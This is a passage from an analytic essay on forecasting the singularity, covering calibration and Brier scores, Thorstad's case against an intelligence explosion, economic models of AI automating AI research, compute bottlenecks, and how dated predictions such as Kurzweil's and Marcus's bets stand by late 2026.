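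Nielsen's ranges rule out both certainty that a singularity will happen and the claim that it is impossible. People who held either view were claiming knowledge they didn't have. But the ranges come from his judgment, and they depend on how many steps he chose. Suppose someone divided the same story into ten steps and allowed each a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The "reasonable" range for the whole would then run from one in ten billion to 35 percent, even though the story hasn't become less likely. Small steps are often nearly certain once the previous one has happened, so an upper limit of 0.9 that is sensible for a big step can be far too low for a small one.

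Writing the numbers down helps mainly by committing a person to a response to new evidence. Someone who gave each of the three steps a 50 percent chance would start with a 12.5 percent chance of all three. If human-level AI then arrived, the first step would be certain and her estimate would have to double to 25 percent, unless she learned something about the other two steps from how it arrived. She could not call the arrival irrelevant or treat it as proof of the rest.

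### What would prove the prediction wrong

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks believers in the singularity have protected themselves from any such revision. He called their view "irrefutable" in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), and repeated the charge in a 2016 essay for Aeon, *Should we be afraid of AI?* In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), he explains that the view is irrefutable because it is "unconstrained by reason and evidence". He also complains that believers prefer dates for the singularity that are close enough to worry people but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong in time.

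He is right about predictions without a date. No observation can refute the claim that machines will surpass people some day, because its defenders can always answer "not yet". A prediction with a date can be refuted. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, for example, will be false at the start of 2030 if none has. Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence also closes in 2030.

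A dated forecast can be checked only if people can recognise the event it predicts. Armstrong and Sotala mention Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in about 2040, and note that a reader would first have to work out what counts as one. They recommend looking for a checkable claim inside a vague one, even if its author might object, while taking care not to weaken or strengthen the original claim.

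Floridi compares the singularity to Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary china pot that orbits the Sun and is too small for any telescope to find. The fact that nobody can disprove the teapot's existence is no reason to believe in it. The comparison is a good answer to someone who says only that superintelligence *could* exist. It doesn't fit Kurzweil's prediction, because people could hardly overlook the singularity he describes, whereas Russell deliberately made his teapot undetectable.

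Floridi also calls the singularity implausible because nothing in computer science suggests that intelligent machines are coming. This argument relies on evidence, so a change in computer science could support the prediction. His charge therefore makes more sense as a complaint about believers, some of whom might respond to every failed prediction by choosing a later date. Identifying them requires watching what believers do when a predicted date passes.

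Floridi's favourite example of good behaviour is Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the networking technology Ethernet. Metcalfe predicted in a 1995 article that the Internet would collapse the following year, and promised to eat his words if it didn't. In 1997 he put the article in a food processor and drank it. Floridi, who hates aubergines, similarly promised to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. Anyone could check the result on that date.

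Floridi calls the opposing camp "AItheists" and says they have a faith of their own. They insist that computers will never do a certain task, and name a new one whenever a computer does it. One machine would be enough to refute a "never", but only if the sceptic has said beforehand which machine would count.

Amnon Eden, lead editor of the 2012 volume that contained the fideism paper, thought critics were often attacking the wrong target. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project think tank, Eden (2016) separates scientific hypotheses from what he calls "pulp" singularities. In the pulp version, familiar from the *Terminator* films, machines come to hate people and hunt them down, whereas in the serious versions the danger comes from machines that are indifferent to people, as builders are to an anthill in the path of a motorway.

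Eden's distinction shows that criticism of a film script doesn't apply to serious authors, but it doesn't show that their ideas are testable. An indifferent superintelligence is more believable than a malicious one, but a prediction about either can lack a date. Eden also listed as an open question whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. A forecaster can avoid that problem by naming tasks. For example, the forecast "By 2035, software will design a better chip than any human team, without human help" can turn out false even if nobody agrees on what intelligence is.

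### Scoring a forecast

A prediction with a probability is harder to judge than a flat "yes" or "no". If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance and the day stays dry, she wasn't necessarily wrong. But many forecasts together show her calibration, which is how closely her probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she gives rain a 70 percent chance. The confident spellers in the 1960 experiment were badly calibrated.

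The Brier score measures the error of each forecast, so lower scores are better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Suppose one person gives a singularity by 2045 a 90 percent chance, another gives it 60 percent, and it doesn't happen. The first scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and the second (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Both thought it more likely than not, but the more confident one gets a penalty more than twice as large.

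The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, her average score will be

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so she does best by stating the chance as she sees it. If she thinks something is 60 percent likely but says 90 percent to sound impressive, she should expect an average score of 0.33 instead of 0.24.

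A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Her average Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.21. A colleague who forecasts a 90 percent chance of rain on 20 days in every 100 and a 15 percent chance on the rest averages 0.12 if she is also well calibrated.

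A singularity happens once or not at all, so a forecast of it can be scored only once, and a reckless forecaster could be right by luck. The alternative is to score people on many smaller questions along the way. The forecasting site Metaculus did this with 111 questions about AI progress, looking from six months to more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had answers by June 2023. Levermore (2023) checked AI experts' 2016 predictions and found that progress had been faster than they expected in writing text and computer code but slower in robotics.

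Skill at such questions may not carry over to events decades away. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence in old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He learned little, partly because many of them were too vague to check.

### Preparing for something without expecting it

Some people who think a singularity is unlikely still want others to prepare for one. In the 2012 symposium, McDermott said that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important subjects, and Dennett said the same about society's dependence on the Internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify at least a hundred people thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the Internet and millions for the environment. Someone who is 99 percent sure that no singularity will come in that time can follow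 this advice, so following it is not a sign of faith.

Floridi has heard people argue at conferences that it is better to be safe than sorry. By that logic, he says, they should carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. He has a point, because "better safe than sorry" gives no reason to think the danger is likely enough to bother with. Chalmers's remark is also conditional, and someone has to show that the chance is about 1 percent. Nielsen's lowest reasonable figure was 0.2 percent, which would still justify twenty people if the number should fall in proportion to the chance.

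A more serious objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can justify anything. Philosophers illustrate this with a story called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to bring you $10 trillion tomorrow. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he will. Multiplying that chance by the $10 trillion gives an expected payment of $10,000, so you should apparently hand over the money. If you think the chance is a thousand times smaller, he only has to promise a thousand times more.

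Chalmers's example is far from a Pascal's mugging, since 1 percent isn't tiny and a hundred salaries aren't much for the world to pay. People buy insurance against less likely disasters. Freitas Groff thinks comparisons with past cases show that the risk from AI isn't a Pascal's mugging either, since even his lowest estimate was 1 in 10,000.

But there is no agreed line between a small chance worth acting on and one to ignore, and scoring forecasts does little to help find it. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 0.000001, so it would take a great many similar events to tell which forecaster was better. When someone multiplies such a small probability by billions of lives, the probability may be only a guess. One safeguard is to settle on the probability before thinking about the stakes, and then ask whether the precaution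 would still be worthwhile if the true probability were ten times lower. Funding a few dozen researchers might easily pass that test, while a worldwide ban on advanced computers would need much better evidence.

### Questions for any forecaster

A reader can put the same questions to someone who predicts a singularity and someone who says it will never happen:

1. What exactly will happen, or fail to happen, and by when? Would two people who disagree about AI agree on the result?
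2. How likely is it, as a number? If the argument has several steps, how likely is each one once the previous step has happened?
3. What would the forecaster expect to see in the next two or three years if the prediction were wrong?
4. Which past cases is the forecaster relying on, and would other reasonable cases give a very different answer?
5. What has the same person predicted before? When a date passed or a machine did the supposedly impossible thing, did the person admit it and explain any change of mind?
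6. Is the forecaster saying that the event will happen, or only that people should be ready in case it does?

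## How much evidence an intelligence explosion needs

Bringsjord and his co-authors said in 2012 that people who believed in the singularity had little or no evidence. Critics today are more likely to say that believers don't have enough. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and economists estimate how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" makes the fullest case that the evidence falls short. Like Clifford, he objects that people are more confident than their evidence allows, though he never calls the belief a faith.

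### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts that machines will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are as far ahead of people as people are ahead of mice. Many things grow quickly for a while, but very few keep it up while they become thousands of times larger. He therefore asks for "correspondingly extraordinary evidence", and doesn't think it is enough to show that such growth is physically possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations.

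An extraordinary claim here is one that was improbable before anyone looked at the evidence. Bayes's rule shows how strong the evidence must then be. Someone who starts with a 1 percent chance of an explosion has odds of 1 to 99. To reach even odds, she needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Someone who starts at 20 percent needs evidence only four times as likely. Thorstad starts low because he compares the explosion with other growth processes, most of which slowed down. Someone who starts from Hanson's list of sudden jumps in growth rates would start higher. The principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence is sound, but how much evidence an explosion needs depends on the starting probability.

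### Four reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad's other reasons are about growth itself. Good ideas become harder to find, much as fishing gets harder once the easy fish are gone. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the people working on it, so handing the work to machines won't bring the easy discoveries back.

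Growth also runs into bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program as much as they like but can't speed up the last tenth, the program will never run more than ten times faster. Chips face physical limits too. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they overheat when packed too tightly. Building a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

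Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

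The argument from physical limits is the weakest of the four, since Chalmers and Kurzweil already allow for a distant limit. The argument about intelligence depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess players measure skill in Elo points, and every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady gain in Elo points is therefore an exponential gain in those odds. Thorstad can fairly reply that believers should say which scale they mean when they predict a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

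### One example from Chalmers and one formula from Bostrom

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His main support for it is a comparison of Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. The example also fails to separate intelligence from a talent for design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

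Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposes that the machine does the work itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. The rate of growth is effort divided by recalcitrance, so it is proportional to *I*², which makes growth hyperbolic. In his example, the first doubling takes seven and a half months. After 17.9 months the machine is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve runs off to infinity at month 18.

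An intelligence explosion requires improvement to get easier as machines get better. As evidence, Bostrom suggested that computers had been doubling in capacity about every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that doubling capacity doesn't double intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the history Bostrom cited shows improvement getting harder.

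That is a good answer to Bostrom, but the same figures also give believers some support. An eighteenfold rise in effort is just over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If the chips had done the research, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers grows fast enough.

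### When machines do the research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for Forethought, uses a simple example to show how the two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Progress stays at a constant pace if the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

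Economists write this as an equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *R* the research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *b*) × *R*^*c*.

A higher *b* means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. The value of *c* measures how much extra researchers help. If *c* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. Once AI does all the research, *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* and dividing by *A* gives

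growth rate = *A*^(*c* − *b*).

When *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(*c* − *b*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*b* − *c*) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if *c* is greater than *b*, or equivalently if *r* = *c*/*b* is greater than 1. The returns to research, *r*, is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the table, *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 days.

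| | *c* = 1.2, so *r* = 1.2 | *c* = 1, so *r* = 1 | *c* = 0.7, so *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | the same | 1.23 times as long |
| Second doubling | 87 days | 100 days | 123 days |
| Third doubling | 76 days | 100 days | 152 days |
| Fifth doubling | 57 days | 100 days | 230 days |
| First ten doublings together | 579 days | 1,000 days | 3,028 days |

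Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. With *r* at 1.2, they take 19 months instead of 33, and the eleventh doubling takes 25 days. Progress accelerates, but fairly gently at first. With *r* at 0.7, the first ten doublings take more than eight years.

The value of *r* shows whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. In Eth and Davidson's example with *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, compared with 23 percent in the table. The figures differ because Eth and Davidson hold *c* at 1 and make ideas harder to find, while the table holds *b* at 1 and makes extra researchers less useful.

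The equation also treats improvement as continuous, although AI companies improve their systems in rounds, and training a large model can take three months or more. By Ord's rule about generation times, rounds of fixed length can't produce infinite growth in a finite time, but they can still produce growth faster than any exponential. For example, if each three-month round raises a system's level by the square of its current level, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year.

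Ord's other criticism, which is more awkward for believers, is that *A* measures efficiency in most of these models, so a higher *A* means more copies of the same machine. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and says nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. A million competent researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have. But he thinks the models give something like a lower limit, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

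### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, does this for several kinds of software. Epoch AI had its best data on Stockfish, a free chess program. Stockfish's developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program, so Epoch AI could compare gains in strength with the number of tests. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is below 1 but not by enough to rule out a true value above 1.

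For the other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of people publishing papers. Its central estimates for these were all above 1, with very wide margins of error. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three branches of AI.

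| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The US economy as a whole (Epoch AI) | about 0.3 | |
| Computer chess (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Three branches of AI (Chan and colleagues) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 90 percent ranges of 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2 |
| AI software, with computing power growing (Eth and Davidson) | 1 to 4 | a best guess |
| AI software, with computing power fixed (Eth and Davidson) | 0.5 to 2 | a best guess |
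| Computer hardware (Eth and Davidson) | 5 to 7 | possibly too high |

Only one of the three ranges for AI lies wholly above 1. All three come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, in which case *r* would be lower if computing power stood still. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and counting those would raise *r*.

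Chan and colleagues calculate how fast an explosion would be if the central estimates were right. The estimates average *c* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last. The calculation starts from today's pace, at which better software takes four and a half months to halve the computing power needed to train a given model. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today.

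A *c* of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume it makes progress at most twice as fast, because researchers duplicate work. Lowering *c* to 1 while keeping *r* the same stretches the 17 months to about 23. That is still dramatic, so the doubt about *c* matters less than whether *r* is above 1.

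The field is also small. Whitfill helped produce the estimates for AI and has written on computing limits, and Eth and Davidson co-wrote the 2026 paper with 20 others. When these papers agree, they often share data or people, so they are not all independent confirmation.

### Whether computing power would get in the way

Research labour would probably be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. AI systems in one test used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, an estimate that Chan and colleagues say could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

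But 20 million researchers would need to test their ideas, and tests use computing power too. A bakery with one oven can't bake much more bread by hiring a thousand bakers, although good bakers might waste fewer loaves. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power if it is above 1, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

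Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for an explosion when only software improves. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still that *r* is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then have set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* shrinks by computing power's share of research. If that share were two-thirds, an *r* of 1.9, the highest of the central estimates for AI, would fall to about 0.63, and progress would slow down.

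Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken alone, this suggests that computing power and labor are easy to substitute for each other, and the first estimate was 2.58. But the largest models grew so much that near-full-size experiments became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, the estimate fell to about zero, which would make computing power a hard limit.

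The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers need experiments at nearly full size. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they point out, this assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could afford never changed, so the second result could be badly wrong.

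Eth and Davidson suggest ways around the limit. Better software reduces the computing power that experiments need, and if it one day lets a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments on that scale. The reply is that the same software also lets the company train a better flagship model on its existing computers. Full-size experiments grow with the flagship, so the company can still run only as many of them as before.

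To get around the shortage of computing power, AI researchers would have to learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. This is encouraging, but Whitfill and Wu show that running experiments at a fixed fraction of the full computing power doesn't change whether an explosion happens. It multiplies the number of useful experiments once, and then the shortage returns. To sustain an explosion, researchers would have to keep getting better at prediction, learning as much from a ten-thousandth of the computing power, then from a hundred-thousandth, and nobody knows how far they could take this.

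Researchers could also look for improvements that need few large experiments. Eth and Davidson mention adjusting a model after its main training, writing better prompts for it and giving it tools, which usually take little computing power. On particular kinds of task, one such improvement can often make a model outperform another trained with five times the computing power. But all the software gains researchers have measured came while computing power was growing, so they don't show how long such improvements would continue on fixed hardware.

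### What AI already does in AI research

In 2012, a machine that improves machines was hypothetical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an early version. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't always better code. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

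Claude is best at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude made it about three times faster, and in April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, AI agents had to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, for about $18,000 of computing. But their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, which is the difficulty at issue in the dispute over small experiments.

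People still choose most of the problems, and Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about goals. Under Thorstad's rule about bottlenecks, if choosing goals takes 5 percent of the original working time and machines do everything else instantly, research can speed up at most twentyfold. That limit would prevent an endless acceleration while those gaps remained, but a twentyfold speedup would still fit a year of progress into less than three weeks.

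Automation is still well short of that. According to a later Anthropic report cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and AI did its part instantly, the remaining 74 percent would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times, but AI also helps with the rest. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level an explosion requires but are probably approaching it.

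These figures come from a company that sells the product, and they measure activity more than progress. A better measure is how quickly the computing power needed for a given result falls. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put many tests on one scale to compare models from different years. They estimated that the computing power needed halves every four and a half months, the figure Chan and colleagues use, which equals roughly a sixfold gain each year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023 put the halving time at about eight months, with a range of 5 to 14.

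The shorter time is weak evidence that an explosion has started. The two studies used different methods, and AI companies were hiring staff and buying chips very quickly throughout, so human researchers with more money could have produced the same acceleration.

In a July note, METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI systems, published the conclusions of two economists who had just written a paper on the subject with seven others. The two economists considered the possible bottlenecks, including data, training and experiments, and didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

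Thorstad could accept that sentence. He says his reasons don't make a singularity physically impossible, and a claim that nobody can rule out may still be unlikely. The economists and Thorstad put the burden of proof in different places because they are answering different questions. METR wants to know which risks to plan for, and a moderate chance of a very rapid acceleration is enough to justify planning. Thorstad asks whether anyone should be confident that the acceleration will come and continue, which would take positive evidence. Chan and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" for a smaller change than the one Thorstad doubts. Years of progress compressed into months would meet their definition, even if machines never got as far ahead of people as people are ahead of mice.

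### Measurements that would move each side

The most useful missing number is *r* with computing power held fixed. A company could estimate it by randomly assigning different amounts of computing power to similar research teams of people and AI systems, then comparing what they discover. If teams with little computing power and many AI researchers kept up with the others, Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks would be much weaker. If their progress stalled, believers would have to give up on an explosion driven by software alone, though they could still hope for one that also involved better chips or more factories. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and METR's economists have also asked for more data.

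Repeating the tests of small experiments with each new generation of models would also help. If a lab can predict a full-size result using a thousandth of the computing power this year and a ten-thousandth next year, computing power is becoming less of a limit. If the fraction stays at a thousandth or rises, the estimate of an elasticity near zero becomes more believable.

Once AI does nearly all the research, changes in the halving time would help show whether AI progress was speeding itself up. Suppose the halving time starts at four and a half months while staff and computing power stay level. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 1.2, it would fall to two and a quarter months after about a year and a half. If *c* is 0.7 instead, it would nearly triple, to almost 13 months, after about three years. Until AI does nearly all the research, anyone reading the trend has to subtract the effects of new staff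 and new chips.

A single period of acceleration wouldn't fully answer Thorstad, who objects that Chalmers's example samples only one early point on the curve. He would need to see *r* stay above 1 through several rounds of improvement, including some after the easy gains had gone. Everyone in this debate expects *r* to fall below 1 eventually, because software can't improve without limit on fixed hardware. If successive estimates went from 1.6 to 1.3 to 1.1 while machines were still only slightly better than human researchers, the explosion would be running out early. If they stayed near 1.6 after software had improved a thousandfold, it would be much harder to say the growth assumptions lacked support.

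## How the predictions and the sceptics' tests have turned out by the end of 2026

Researchers may need years to find out whether AI progress can keep speeding itself up. The older predictions are easier to check, because many of their dates have passed and machines have attempted the tasks that sceptics chose as tests.

### The early dates

Good's two predicted dates, 1978 and 2000, were both wrong. The later miss is forgivable because he had called that prediction only more probable than not, and predictions that are slightly more likely than not should fail almost half the time. The year 2021, which the fideism paper attributes to Yudkowsky, also passed without a superintelligence.

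| Forecast | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: a machine designs a better one | 1978 | Missed |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, according to the fideism paper: the singularity | 2021 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | about 2023 | Missed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
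| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Vinge had said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but chipmakers responded by putting many processors side by side. The computing power a dollar could buy kept growing, though more slowly than Kurzweil had forecast.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in late 2022 for $1,599 (roughly $1,000 in 2001 money), does about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second. That is 1/250 of Kurzweil's figure, although the gap is narrower for the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems often use. Matching his figure in ordinary calculations would take about eight more doublings, which means eight years at the one doubling a year that he reported in 2001, or twenty at the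 more recent pace of about two and a half years per doubling.

AI advanced anyway, because companies filled data centres with chips that cost far more than $1,000. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra allowed for this growing investment when she estimated that AI developers would have enough computing power for AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that her assumptions were largely right but her date was about twenty years too late, though nobody can be sure about the date until AGI arrives. Moravec's earlier estimate, which like hers compared computers with brains, gave 2010 and was too early, so this method can err in either direction.

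Kurzweil's 2029 date is the subject of a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding rules, under which three judges interview each candidate for two hours. Barnett (2020) put the question to Metaculus users in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 of them gave Kurzweil a combined 85 percent chance of winning. Kurzweil could have claimed victory in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Instead, he found the program lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it, as *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts. This suggests that he does not accept just any evidence for his belief.

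### Conversation

The fideism paper's 2012 claim that a toddler used language better than any machine was fair at the time. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, offered a grand prize for a program that robustly passed the Turing test. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the organisers never awarded it, and the contest ended in 2020.

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a separate prediction, not the pass mark. The test in Turing's original game was whether a machine could fool questioners as often as a man pretending to be a woman could, whereas modern versions usually test whether questioners can tell the machine from a real person.

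UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes controlled experiments of this kind that Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran with nearly 500 people. Each questioner exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the experimenters told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, questioners picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without a character to play, it was picked 36 percent of the time and failed the test. But questioners were then right only 64 percent of the time, so even this result met Turing's prediction, about 25 years late.

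In the same experiments, judges took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for a human 23 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o at 21 percent. GPT-4o could answer far more questions, so the judges can't have been deciding mainly by knowledge. Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) preregistered the prediction that a machine would do worse in Finnish. They ran 36 games, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Judges chose correctly in 17 games and wrongly in 16, and in the other three they were too unsure for their choice to count either way. With so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. Judges who relied on slang and grammar did worse than chance, while questions about the known weaknesses of language models worked better.

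ChatGPT 5.2, the model tested in Finland, also wrote its own instructions for posing as a human. This weakens one of Bergen's reservations, that models may be able to seem human without being able to work out how. No toddler could pass as an adult in such a game, so the fideism paper's comparison with a toddler no longer holds.

### Programs and proofs

The fair version of the paper's programming test uses exercises from an introductory class. A typical exercise is to write a program that computes σ(n), defined as the sum of all the whole numbers that divide n. Any leading AI system can now write such a program in seconds.

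AI systems can also do much longer programming jobs. METR measures a job's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes. The philosopher Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI systems complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

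The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set a harder version of the programming test in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. One of his five tests was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Another was to convert any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Supporters raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not reply.

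In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Others then verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects any proof with a mistake in it. A proof in Lean is a kind of program, and the theorem is its specification, so the task resembles the fideism paper's test but is far harder.

It doesn't yet settle Marcus's test, which requires success on arbitrary proofs, not just a famous one. In a later bet that runs to the end of 2027, Marcus allows about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Judges can apply those terms without deciding whether a machine really understands mathematics.

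### The 2022 forecasting tournament

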